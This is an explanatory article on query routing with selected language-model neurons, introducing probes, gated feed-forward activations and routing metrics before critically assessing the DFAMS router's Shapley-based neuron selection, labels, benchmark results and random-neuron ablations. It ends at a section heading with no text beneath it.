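# Routing queries with selected language-model neurons: what activation probes can and cannot capture

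## Neurons, probes and routers

Query routing means deciding which language model should answer a user's question, or which collection of documents a system should search to help answer it. The program that decides is called a router, and it needs the question in numerical form. Most routers get the numbers from a text encoder, a small model that turns a passage into a vector (a list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A newer approach runs the question through a large language model, stops before the model writes anything, and copies some of the numbers the model has computed. *DFAMS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a router of this kind, which uses the values of a selected set of the model's neurons to choose where to search.

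A language model presumably computes something different when answering a question about tenancy law than when answering one about integrals, and a router might use that difference. But the difference could reflect only the question's vocabulary, and it could appear in almost any set of neurons.

### Choosing a model, choosing a knowledge base

Lee (2026) explains in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* that the best model in a pool still gets some questions wrong that another model gets right, so a router that always chose well would beat any single model, and at lower cost. To train and test a router, researchers put the same questions to every model in the pool and mark each answer right or wrong.

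A router can also choose among knowledge bases, or separate document collections. *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (Dhasade et al., 2025) notes that, in medicine, the PubMed collection helped with every set of questions, while StatPearls and Wikipedia helped only in particular cases and a textbook collection was mostly irrelevant to one set. Searching every collection guarantees coverage, but each extra search takes time and computation. The DFAMS router outputs the number of documents to fetch from each knowledge base. For example, an output of 0, 7, 3 means fetching none from the first, seven from the second and three from the third.

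The two tasks define the right choice differently. In routing to knowledge bases, the right choice is a label someone has given the question. Each DFAMS training question is labelled with one knowledge base, or with "Others" if the model can answer without a search. Recognising the question's domain (its subject area, as the labeller saw it) is therefore most of what the task requires. In routing to models, the right choice depends on which models succeed on the question, and that can change between two questions about the same point of tenancy law.

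### From a query to a vector

To process the question "Can a tenant withhold rent if the heating fails?", a language model first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector twice. First, an attention step adds information from other tokens, so the vector for "rent" can pick up something from "withhold". Then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. The running total for each token is called the hidden state, or residual stream.

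This pass over the whole prompt, before any output, is called prefill. Every model has to do it, but a router that uses a separate model to read the prompt adds an extra prefill. The overhead can be small; Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, put it at 0.76 percent of cost and 0.79 percent of response time for a pool of large models.

Neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the plain form of the block, which in slightly simpler notation is

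$$a = \sigma(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \text{output} = W_2\,a + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of one token. The matrix $W_1$ maps it to a much longer vector, and $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of $a$ is one neuron's activation. $W_2$ then maps $a$ back to the length of the hidden state, so each neuron contributes a fixed vector scaled by its activation.

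In some papers, "neuron" means any coordinate of any internal vector, including the hidden state, which obscures a difference between the hidden state and $a$. Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry of $a$ separately, there is some reason to expect each entry to have its own meaning, whereas nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates of the hidden state. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this difference in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* when they looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for subject-verb agreement. Sets from the middle of the feed-forward block were about a hundred times smaller than sets from its output.

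Most current models use a gated block instead. The commonest variety, according to *Prox* (2026), is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all have:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Every neuron now has two sets of input weights, so "the neuron's activation" could mean the Swish value, the up value or their product. Suppose the gate side of a neuron gives 2 for two different questions, while the up side gives −3 for the first and +3 for the second. Swish turns the 2 into about 1.76, so the products are about −5.3 and +5.3. A router that reads the Swish value gets the same number from this neuron for both questions, while one that reads the product gets opposite signs. The sign determines whether the neuron adds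 its output vector to the hidden state or subtracts it, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the same neuron can do either, depending on the context.

Papers differ on which value to use as a neuron's activation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the value after the nonlinearity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use the product, as do Arora and colleagues. The product seems the better choice because it is the only one of the three values that reaches the rest of the model. Yang and colleagues give the plain, ungated formula but ran DFAMS on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which both have gated blocks, so the formula doesn't specify which value the router receives.

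Prefill produces one activation per neuron per token, and pooling reduces these to the single value per neuron that a router needs. If a neuron takes the values 0, 0, 6, 0 over a four-token query, averaging gives 1.5, taking the maximum gives 6 and taking the last token gives 0. One reason to use the last token is that attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last position can draw on the entire prompt, as Varshney and colleagues note. Averaging includes every token but hides the differences between them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, warn that after averaging over French text, a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs both look like neurons for French. The pooled values from the neurons the designer selected make up the query representation.

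### A probe on three neurons

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations while the language model itself stays fixed. Here is one small enough to work by hand, with invented numbers:

| Question | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a tenant withhold rent? | law | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Is a verbal contract binding? | law | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
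| What is the integral of x²? | mathematics | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Is 91 prime? | mathematics | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, the law questions score 1.5 and 1.4 and the mathematics questions −1.5 and −1.3, so a positive score can indicate law. A new question with activations 1.5, 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.8 and goes to law. In practice, the weights are fitted automatically, often by logistic regression, and thousands of neurons may be available.

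The procedure doesn't show why neuron 2 is highly active on the mathematics questions. It may respond to mathematics, or it may respond to digits, since both mathematics questions contain a digit and neither law question does. If it responds to digits, the router would misroute a tenancy question that mentions a rent of 900 a month. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem: a probe that learns to separate politicians' names from random tokens may have learned only to detect people. What we can conclude from a probe therefore depends on the contrasting examples chosen.

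### How to score a router

Classification accuracy is the share of questions on which the router or probe agrees with the labeller, and it suits the choice of a knowledge base. For the choice among models the usual measure is routing accuracy, the share of questions that the chosen model goes on to answer correctly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, define it together with its ceiling:

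$$A_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{i,\,r(q_i)}, \qquad A_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m Y_{i,m}$$

$Y_{i,m}$ is 1 if model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $r(q_i)$ is the model the router picks for that question. The oracle is a hypothetical router that uses the known values of $Y_{i,m}$ to pick a model that answers correctly whenever one exists. If model A answers only questions 1, 2 and 3 of five correctly, and model B only 3 and 4, always using A scores 60 percent and the oracle scores 80 percent.

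Many routers first estimate each model's chance of success, and AUC (the area under the ROC curve) measures how well those estimates rank questions. It is the probability that a random question the model got right received a higher estimate than a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A good AUC does not guarantee good routing. If the estimates for two models are both high on easy questions and low on hard ones, each set of estimates can have an excellent AUC but barely help the router choose between the models.

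*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on a shared pool of small models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores as 48.79 percent for random choice, 68.01 for the best single model, 71.94 for the best router and 91.64 for the oracle. Li and colleagues also computed a "dataset oracle", which sends each dataset as a whole to the model that does best on it and scores 73.10. Even perfect knowledge of which dataset a question came from would therefore close only about a fifth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle.

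Lee got a much larger share from the same sort of information. Of 294 questions, the best single model missed 29 that some other model answered correctly twice in a row, and a fixed table from task type to model recovered 21 of them. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, which inflates its score. Requiring two correct answers also removes lucky ones, which inflate an oracle's score. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested five versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed, and reproduced 0.096 of an apparent 0.113 oracle gap without assuming that the versions had different strengths. The effect was small with a pool of different models. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with the majority verdict of ten, their oracle fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent.

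### Three claims about selected neurons

Suppose a probe on 200 chosen neurons separates law from mathematics with 95 percent accuracy. A reader might take that accuracy as evidence for three different claims, but each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| **Decodability:** a probe can read the domain from the activations | Accuracy on held-out questions, which played no part in training |
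| **Selection:** the chosen neurons carry the domain better than other neurons | A random-subset baseline: the same pipeline on equally many random neurons |
| **Reliance:** the model relies on those neurons for that domain | An ablation: disable the neurons, see what the model does worse, and compare with disabling random ones |

The 95 percent result supports decodability, provided the probe was not trained on the test questions. Held-out questions from the same dataset still share its format and phrasing, so a stricter test uses questions from another dataset.

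A probe's high accuracy does not show that its neurons were selected well. In the toy example, a probe on neuron 1 alone sorts all four questions correctly, but so does a probe on neuron 2 alone, so a method that picked neuron 1 would deserve no credit for its perfect score. Comparing selected neurons with random ones also requires using the same classifier for both. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) paired two kinds of classifier with several rankings of neurons (here, coordinates of a word's hidden state). In about half of their 156 settings, one classifier with a random or even deliberately reversed ranking beat the other classifier with its own best ranking. When the classifier was the same, the selected neurons usually did better than random ones.

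Reliance is harder still to establish, because it concerns the language model itself, while a probe is added from outside. Ablation tests for it by setting the neurons to zero or to their average value. Arora and colleagues mostly use the average, since zero can push the model into states it never normally enters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe can use features the model relies on much less. They took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites it as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary). Removing features that mattered to the probe but ranked low for the model's output flipped 6 percent of the model's True/False answers, against 1 percent for random features. Removing features that ranked high for both flipped 13 to 27 percent.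 When they ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated on the other, the difference between the two groups remained but shrank, to 12.2 against 8.5 percent.

Information can also affect a model's output when a probe can barely read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for some middle-layer vectors in an image model that counts objects. The vectors influenced the count, but a probe could read it from them only weakly. If an ablation does not harm performance, that does not prove the model can do without the information. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that removing a single direction from the hidden state is not a test of necessity. The model may hold the same information along other directions, where a retrained probe could still find it.

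Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Whatever the cause, the sharing causes problems for routers. If information about law is spread over thousands of neurons, a random few hundred will carry enough of it for a good probe, and careful selection gains little. And if a neuron that is highly active on legal questions also serves an unrelated purpose, its high activation does not show that the model uses it for law.

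In an extreme case, Shabalin and Piotrowski detected 1,500 two-word phrases from neurons with sparse probes, which may use only a few units. The average AUC was 0.988, but the selected neurons' strongest activations fell on the phrase being detected close to 0 percent of the time.

Individual neurons can still be useful units. Gurnee and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that seem dedicated to a single context, such as Python code, and Arora and colleagues accounted almost completely for subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations tend to share one meaning, while its broader range mixes several, which may partly explain why neurons can seem both specific and ambiguous. A router that averages over a whole prompt combines the few strong activations with many moderate ones, whose meanings are less distinct.

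## DFAMS: two thousand neurons used to choose a knowledge base

DFAMS, which Yang and colleagues at Peking University released in August 2025, uses 2,000 selected neurons in a language model to decide which document collections to search. It averages each neuron's activation over the prompt and bases the decision on the resulting vector. On questions written from Wikipedia passages, it picks the right collection 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when the 2,000 neurons are chosen at random.

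DFAMS is intended for collections that must stay with their owners, such as a hospital's patient records. Each owner runs the language model on its own training questions and shares only the resulting vectors, and a central router learns from those.

### Scoring the neurons

To find useful neurons, DFAMS gives the model a prompt that lists the knowledge bases and asks which one a query most likely belongs to, with "others" as the answer if none fits. In one example from the paper, the query is "What is Ally's main goal before her family moves to Chicago?" and the correct answer is Media_and_Entertainment. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct name. A neuron scores well if it helps lower the loss.

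The queries for this step are separate from the training and test questions because the researchers think ordinary benchmark questions mix several user intents and would give spurious scores. But their own prompt sets a specific task, so a neuron that helps the model find a name in a list and copy it would also lower the loss, whatever the question was about.

The score approximates the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. A player's Shapley value is how much the result improves when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. Here the players are neurons and an improvement is a drop in the loss. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with two neurons switched off, 1.4 with only the first on, 1.5 with only the second on and 0.5 with both on. The first neuron lowers the loss by 0.6 if it joins first and by 1.0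 if it joins second, so its value is 0.8. The second neuron's value is 0.7, and the two values add up to the total drop of 1.5.

An exact calculation would need the loss for every subset of many thousands of neurons. Yang and colleagues instead treat the loss as a quadratic function of the neurons' values:

$$\phi_j = -g_j\theta_j \;-\; \tfrac12\,\omega_{jj}H_{jj}\theta_j^2 \;-\; \tfrac12\,\theta_j\sum_{k\neq j}\omega_{jk}H_{jk}\theta_k$$

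Here $\theta_j$ is the value of neuron $j$, and the gradient $g_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that value. $H_{jk}$ is an entry of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and measures how neuron $j$'s slope changes as neuron $k$ changes. The first term is the effect of switching the neuron on if the loss were a straight line. The second term corrects for the curvature of the loss as that neuron's value changes.

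The third term divides up the interactions. In the example, the two neurons lower the loss by 0.6 and 0.5 on their own but by 1.5 together, and each receives half of the extra 0.4. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) proves in a lemma that the factor of one half comes from the random ordering. Any other player joins before player $j$ half the time, so on average player $j$ is credited with half of each interaction.

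Reimplementing the score would require choosing values for the weights $\omega$, which are not stated, and deciding what $\theta$ means, since it stands for a neuron's activation in one sentence and for a model parameter in the next. The minus signs on the last two terms are also puzzling. They are right if the derivatives are computed with the neurons switched off. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, computes them with the neurons at their actual values, and both terms should then be positive. The full Hessian would be enormous, so the method also needs some shortcut. *MODEL SHAPLEY* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with DFAMS, estimates the curvature from gradients, one block of parameters at a time.

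Shapley values also give credit to redundant neurons, which is a drawback when choosing a compact set. If either of two neurons alone lowers the loss by 1, and both together also lower it by 1, each gets a value of 0.5, although removing either one would not raise the loss. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* reports that Shapley values systematically give redundant parameters too much weight. A router that uses such a ranking may select many neurons that carry the same information.

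The researchers add up the scores by layer and keep layers 26 and 27, near the end of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, their main model. Within each layer they put neighbouring neurons into groups of 20 and keep the 50 groups with the highest scores, or 1,000 of the layer's 18,944 neurons. The grouping is hard to justify because the order of neurons in a feed-forward block is arbitrary. One could shuffle them along with their weights without changing what the model computes. There is therefore no particular reason to group neighbours together, and a selected group may well mix a few high-scoring neurons with ordinary ones.

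### The values the router receives

Yang and colleagues give a plain formula for a neuron's value after the nonlinearity, but according to their implementation notes, the features come from mlp.up_proj. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, that component computes only the up side of the gated block, $W_{\text{up}}h$, before the gate is applied. Suppose a neuron has an up value of 3 and a gate value of −6. Swish turns −6 into about −0.015, so the neuron's activation is about −0.04, but DFAMS records it as 3.

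Strictly speaking, then, the 2,000 numbers are one of the two factors that make up a neuron's activation. They are also a linear function of the hidden state. Multiplying by $W_{\text{up}}$ and averaging over $n$ tokens can happen in either order:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_{\text{sel}}\,h_t \;=\; W_{\text{sel}}\,\bar h$$

$W_{\text{sel}}$ contains the 1,000 selected rows of a layer's $W_{\text{up}}$, and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state entering the block. Each number DFAMS uses is a fixed weighted sum of the 3,584 coordinates of $\bar h$. Selecting neurons means selecting 1,000 of these sums per layer, which can't contain any information that $\bar h$ lacks. A thousand sums chosen at random would also preserve much of the information in $\bar h$, which probably helps explain how well the random neurons perform.

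### From 2,000 numbers to a search plan

The 2,000 numbers go into a small trained network, the Align-MLP, which has three layers, a hidden width of 512 and an output of the same length as its input. The language model itself stays frozen. Training uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for giving similar vectors to questions with the same knowledge base and dissimilar vectors to questions with different ones. For question $i$ in a training batch, the loss is

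$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(r_i\cdot r_p/t)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(r_i\cdot r_a/t)}$$

where $r_i$ is the network's output for the question, $P(i)$ is the set of other questions in the batch with the same label, and $t$ is a constant called the temperature, which is 0.07 here. A low temperature exaggerates differences in similarity. A question with similarity 0.9 weighs about 73 times as much in the sum as one with similarity 0.6.

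In the last training epochs, DFAMS adds a second loss with a weight of 0.05. It clusters the vectors of each knowledge base with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and calls the centre of each cluster a prototype. The second loss pulls every question towards its nearest prototype and away from the others. Several prototypes are meant to represent the different subtopics in a knowledge base, which a single centre would blur. Three prototypes per knowledge base worked best.

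When a new query arrives, the router computes its cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) to every prototype. If even the highest similarity falls below a threshold, DFAMS doesn't search at all and the model answers from memory. The threshold is 0.85 for the Wikipedia collections and 0.95 for the medical ones. Otherwise the router takes the few most similar prototypes, a set $I$, and divides $T$ documents among the knowledge bases they belong to:

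$$w_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\sum_{i\in I,\;k_i=k} s_i}{\sum_{i\in I} s_i}\cdot T \right\rfloor$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity to prototype $i$, $k_i$ is that prototype's knowledge base, and the brackets round down. Suppose $T$ is 10 and the three prototypes nearest to a medical query have similarities 0.96, 0.90 and 0.60. The first two belong to the textbook collection and the third to PubMed. The similarities add up to 2.46, so textbooks get 1.86/2.46 × 10 = 7.56, which becomes 7, and PubMed gets 0.60/2.46 × 10 = 2.44, which becomes 2. That makes nine documents instead of ten, because the published formula doesn't reassign documents lost to rounding. With three knowledge bases, rounding can lose up to two documents.

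### Where the labels come from

For the main dataset, Wiki, Yang and colleagues divided a million English Wikipedia passages into ten knowledge bases by clustering the passages' embeddings, the vectors a text encoder produces for them. A language model then wrote multiple-choice questions from individual passages, and each question took the label of its passage's cluster. The correct knowledge base for a question therefore depends on the text encoder. To do well, a router has to infer roughly where the source passage lies in the encoder's space, which depends largely on its topic.

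The medical dataset, Med, has four knowledge bases that differ by type of publication: PubMed, the clinical reference StatPearls, textbooks and medical Wikipedia. Topic therefore helps much less in choosing between them. If the model writes a question about ibuprofen and blood pressure from a textbook passage, the label is "textbooks", although the other three collections may answer it equally well. Dhasade et al., who built the comparison system RAGRoute, labelled the same four sources more permissively. They ranked documents retrieved from all four sources together and marked a source as relevant if any of its documents reached the top of the list. By that standard, StatPearls was relevant to 89.32 percent of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and a question could have more than one relevant source.

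The dedicated routers DFAMS, RAGRoute and RopMura all score lower on Med than on Wiki, even though Med has only four collections to choose from and Wiki has ten. Arbitrary labels would produce this pattern, and they limit how accurate a router can be, whichever neurons it uses.

The third dataset, PEP, consists of Chinese-language company policies in four collections. It has only 344 test questions, compared with 8,879 in Wiki and 2,975 in Med. Each training question needs one knowledge base or none, but some test questions in Wiki (969 of them) and Med need passages from several. For those, a router's choice counts as correct if it includes every knowledge base needed.

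### Results against other routers

| Method | How it reads the query | Wiki | Med | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A 70B model names the knowledge base | 32.47 | 48.82 | 66.86 |
| Prompt with reasoning | The same, after writing out its reasoning | 58.67 | 48.82 | 77.91 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to name the knowledge base | 41.13 | 49.35 | 68.76 |
| RopMura | Small text encoder, compared with prototypes | 62.83 | 53.09 | 75.92 |
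| RAGRoute | Small text encoder, one classifier per knowledge base | 76.07 | 69.04 | 51.47 |
| DFAMS | Selected neurons of Qwen2.5-7B | 85.03 | 71.81 | 82.85 |

DFAMS does best on all three datasets. It beats RAGRoute by 9 points on Wiki and by just under 3 on Med. On PEP, the closest method is prompting with reasoning, which scores 5 points lower. PEP has so few test questions that this gap is only about 1.6 standard errors.

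These comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing neurons. In Yang and colleagues' setup, RAGRoute encodes Wiki and Med queries with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text encoder hundreds of times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. RAGRoute also has a different training objective, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each knowledge base and no prototypes. DFAMS could be better because of the bigger model, the contrastive training or the neurons. Dhasade et al. themselves gave RAGRoute richer inputs: the query's embedding, the average embedding of the source's documents and the source's identity. For medical questions they used MedCPT, an encoder made for biomedical text. A fairer baseline would be a strong text encoder feeding DFAMS's own alignment network.

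The fine-tuning result also looks wrong. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the task gets 41 percent on Wiki, while the small alignment network gets 81 percent using randomly chosen neurons from the same model. The model's activations evidently contain the information needed for the task, so the fine-tuning was probably set up badly.

Better routing barely improved the final answers on Wiki. With documents from DFAMS, Qwen2.5-7B answered 78.94 percent of the questions correctly, against 78.40 with RAGRoute and 77.20 with one merged index of everything. The difference from RAGRoute is within sampling error. Without any documents the model answered 59.30 percent correctly, so retrieval matters far more here than the choice of collection. Presumably a passage from a neighbouring cluster often works just as well. On Med, DFAMS reached 82.82 percent against 73.64 for RAGRoute, but RopMura reached 82.01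 despite choosing the labelled source only 53 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested routers trained on Wiki and Med on subsets of two other benchmarks, MMLU and MIRAGE. With Qwen2.5-7B, DFAMS beat the next-best method by 5.4 and 9.9 points in answer accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.5 and 1.5 points. The retrieval figures may warrant some caution, because the share of correct documents that DFAMS retrieves is identical for the two models to two decimals (53.83 percent on Wiki and 42.82 percent on Med), although the models' routing accuracies differ.

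DFAMS takes 0.13 seconds to run a query through a 7B model, more than fifty times as long as RAGRoute's 0.0023 seconds. It makes up the time by searching fewer sources, and finishes routing and retrieval on Med in 1.48 seconds, compared with 1.64 for RAGRoute. A merged index takes 3.89 seconds, and prompting the 70B model takes 15.59.

### Deciding whether to search at all

The researchers compared how DFAMS and *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which also reads a model's internal values, choose between searching and answering from memory. *Probing-RAG* has the model write a short rationale and an answer, averages the hidden states over those tokens, and trains probes to predict whether the answer is correct. If the probes predict an error, the system retrieves documents and the model tries again. Across five question-answering datasets, this raised the average accuracy of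 the small model Gemma-2B from 29.2 percent without retrieval to 35.8 percent. Always retrieving once gave 27.4 percent, since irrelevant documents can cause the model to miss questions it would otherwise have got right.

Probing-RAG, by Baek and colleagues, decides after the model has written an answer and trains on whether such answers were correct. DFAMS decides before the model has written anything and trains on whether each question was labeled "Others" in advance. The two methods score nearly the same in Yang and colleagues' comparison, with 99.95 percent for DFAMS and 99.98 percent for Probing-RAG on Wiki, and 93.67 percent for DFAMS and 92.80 percent for Probing-RAG on Med.

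The Wiki scores are suspiciously good. One method made about four mistakes in 8,879 questions and the other about two, and nobody can predict with that accuracy whether a model knows a particular fact. More likely, the 900 questions that need no search differ from the rest in some obvious way, such as their origin or phrasing, and both methods detect it. The third method, a plain prompt, scored 69.73 percent, below the 89.9 percent that a router would have scored by searching every time.

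### What the selection adds

In their most direct test of the neurons, Yang and colleagues replaced the selected ones with 2,000 random neurons, and then with a "full" vector of 3,584 numbers. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state has that width, so "full" must mean the hidden state of one layer, not all of its feed-forward neurons. They tested each input with and without the trained alignment network.

| Input | Wiki, untrained | Wiki, trained | Med, untrained | Med, trained |
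|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random neurons | 53.19 | 81.49 | 42.90 | 66.47 |
| Full hidden state | 64.05 | 82.42 | 52.67 | 68.36 |
| 2,000 selected neurons | 67.74 | 85.03 | 54.68 | 71.81 |

Even untrained, random neurons score 53 percent on Wiki, compared with about 10 percent for guessing among ten collections. The domain, as the clustering defines it, can be decoded from more or less any part of the model.

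On Wiki, the complete system scores 31.84 points higher than untrained random neurons. Training the alignment network on random neurons yields 28.30 of those points (89 percent), and replacing the random neurons with selected ones adds the other 3.54. On Med, training yields 23.57 of 28.91 points (82 percent), and selection adds 5.34.

These shares depend on which step is added first. If selection comes before training, it adds 14.55 points on Wiki, and the researchers emphasise this larger figure as evidence for their hypothesis. Averaging over both orders, as a Shapley value would, gives selection a share of about 9 of the 31.84 points. But nobody would deploy the untrained version, so the practical decision whether to select neurons should rest on the 3.54 points that selection adds after training.

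Training probably shrinks the gap because a trained network can learn to ignore useless neurons. Without training, every coordinate affects the comparison between vectors, so a useless neuron makes it less accurate. Something similar may explain why the selected neurons beat the full hidden state by 2.61 points on Wiki and 3.45 on Med. The selected neurons are linear sums of hidden states, so they can't hold more information than the layers they come from. But they draw on two layers, while the full vector apparently draws on one, and their useful information may be in a form that a small network learns more easily.

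DFAMS's advantage over RAGRoute depends more on neuron selection on Med than on Wiki. On Wiki, random neurons beat RAGRoute by 5.42 points, so about 60 percent of DFAMS's advantage does not depend on which neurons it uses. On Med, random neurons lose to RAGRoute, 66.47 to 69.04, and so does the full hidden state, so the whole advantage over a small text encoder depends on the selection.

The selected neurons would almost certainly have outperformed random ones on a different sample of questions too. On Wiki, with 8,879 test questions, an accuracy of about 85 percent has a standard error of 0.38 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 0.56 points. The 3.54-point gap is more than six times that. On Med, the gap is 5.34 points, about four and a half times its standard error of about 1.2 points. Both methods answered the same questions, which usually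 makes the standard error of the difference smaller than these estimates.

A different random sample of neurons might have given a different result, since accuracy varies somewhat with the neurons drawn and with the starting point for training the network. Measuring that variation takes repeated runs. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with the paper at the ACL conference, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state that they ran each experiment only once because of limited computing resources and the cost of generating answers. But the ablation measures only the choice of knowledge base, which doesn't require generating answers, and the alignment network trains at about a minute per epoch. With 13 epochs for Wiki, ten more random draws would have taken a little over two hours, plus the time to extract the activations.

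The description of the ablation gives the number of random neurons but not the layers they came from. If the researchers drew them from the whole model, many came from layers that are worse for choosing a knowledge base, and part of the 3.54-point difference is due to choosing layers 26 and 27. Drawing random neurons from only those two layers would show how much the neuron-level ranking adds, which may be less than 3.54 points.

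Learning-rate tuning could also explain some of the gap. DFAMS reaches 85.03 percent accuracy at a learning rate of 0.0001, but 83.22 percent at half that rate and 83.56 percent at 0.0005. Yang and colleagues don't report trying different rates for the random neurons, which might have scored a point or two higher at a rate that suited them better. Selection probably does help, since the advantage appears on two datasets, with and without training, but the size of that advantage is much less certain than a figure with two decimal places would suggest.

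### Layers and model sizes

The researchers also checked whether their score finds good layers, by routing PEP questions with the neurons of one layer at a time.

| Layer | Shapley score | Mean activation | Gradient (millionths) | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.1895 | −10.19 | 1.030 | 72.51 |
| 26 | 0.3765 | 7.53 | 0.671 | 72.70 |
| 4 | 0.1357 | 3.13 | 0.662 | 56.61 |
| 3 | 0.1339 | 3.89 | 0.615 | 46.17 |
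| 15 | 0.0737 | 4.36 | 0.635 | 27.83 |

The Shapley score ranks the layers roughly in order of accuracy, but the size of the score means little. Layer 26 matches layer 27's accuracy with a third of the score, while layers 3 and 4 have almost the same score but differ by ten points in accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the Shapley score is a more reliable guide than activations or gradients. But they didn't need it to choose a layer, because the gradient also ranks layers 27 and 26 highest, as does the activation if its sign is ignored. The table covers only five layers, so it can't show whether another layer with a lower score would have been more accurate.

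Layer 15's accuracy of 27.83 percent is puzzling because it is close to guessing among four collections and "others". Each layer adds to the hidden state and seldom erases it, so whatever allowed layer 4 to reach 57 percent should still be largely present at layer 15. The information may be there in a form that this particular readout can't detect. If so, the accuracies reflect how well the readout suits each layer as much as what the layer contains.

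In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores rise in the first few layers, fall in the middle and rise again at the end. The researchers take this to mean that early layers capture the user's intent and late layers activate knowledge of the domain. The late rise has a simpler explanation. The score measures contributions to producing the name of a knowledge base, and the last layers are closest to the output, so they would probably score highly for almost any prompt that asks for a specific word.

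Model size makes little difference. On Wiki, DFAMS gets 81.23 percent with the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5, 83.91 with the 3B version and 85.03 with the 7B one. Using fourteen times as many parameters adds 3.8 points, about as much as selecting neurons does, since the 7B model gets 81.49 with random neurons. A 0.5B model stores far fewer facts than a 7B one, so a router that works nearly as well with it can't depend much on the larger model's knowledge of each subject. Recognising the topic is apparently enough, and small models do that well.

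### Doctor or student

Yang and colleagues present DFAMS as detecting more than a question's topic. The first contribution they list is revealing a "dynamic information flow" in language models that encodes both the user's intent and knowledge of subdomains. Their example is the question "Can hypertensive patients use ibuprofen?" A student who asks it wants basic pharmacology, while a doctor wants clinical evidence, and the model supposedly infers who is asking and activates different neurons for each. In the first version of the paper, they wrote in the figure's caption that these differences "can be reflected" in the model's information flow. A later version labels the same figure a hypothesised process.

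The experiments don't test this hypothesis. None of the datasets pairs the same question with two kinds of user, and the labels record which collection a passage came from. The accuracies above would be the same if the model did not represent who was asking.

The example couldn't work as described in any case, because a language model's activations during prefill depend only on the text it receives. If a doctor and a student type the same query with nothing before it, every neuron takes the same value for both, and DFAMS sends both to the same collection. The activations can differ only if the prompt also contains something about the user, such as an earlier message or a job title.

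A real test would add that context, for example by putting a few sentences from a ward round or a first-year pharmacology course before the ibuprofen question. One could then ask people in each position which source they would want and check whether the router chooses the same one. The added sentences would have to avoid giveaway words like "patient" and "exam", because otherwise a router could pass just by counting them.

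DFAMS offers only indirect evidence about whether the model itself uses the selected neurons to recognise a domain. The Shapley-style score estimates how switching neurons off would change the loss, but the researchers never switch any off to check.

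## Do selected neurons beat random ones, and do they transfer?

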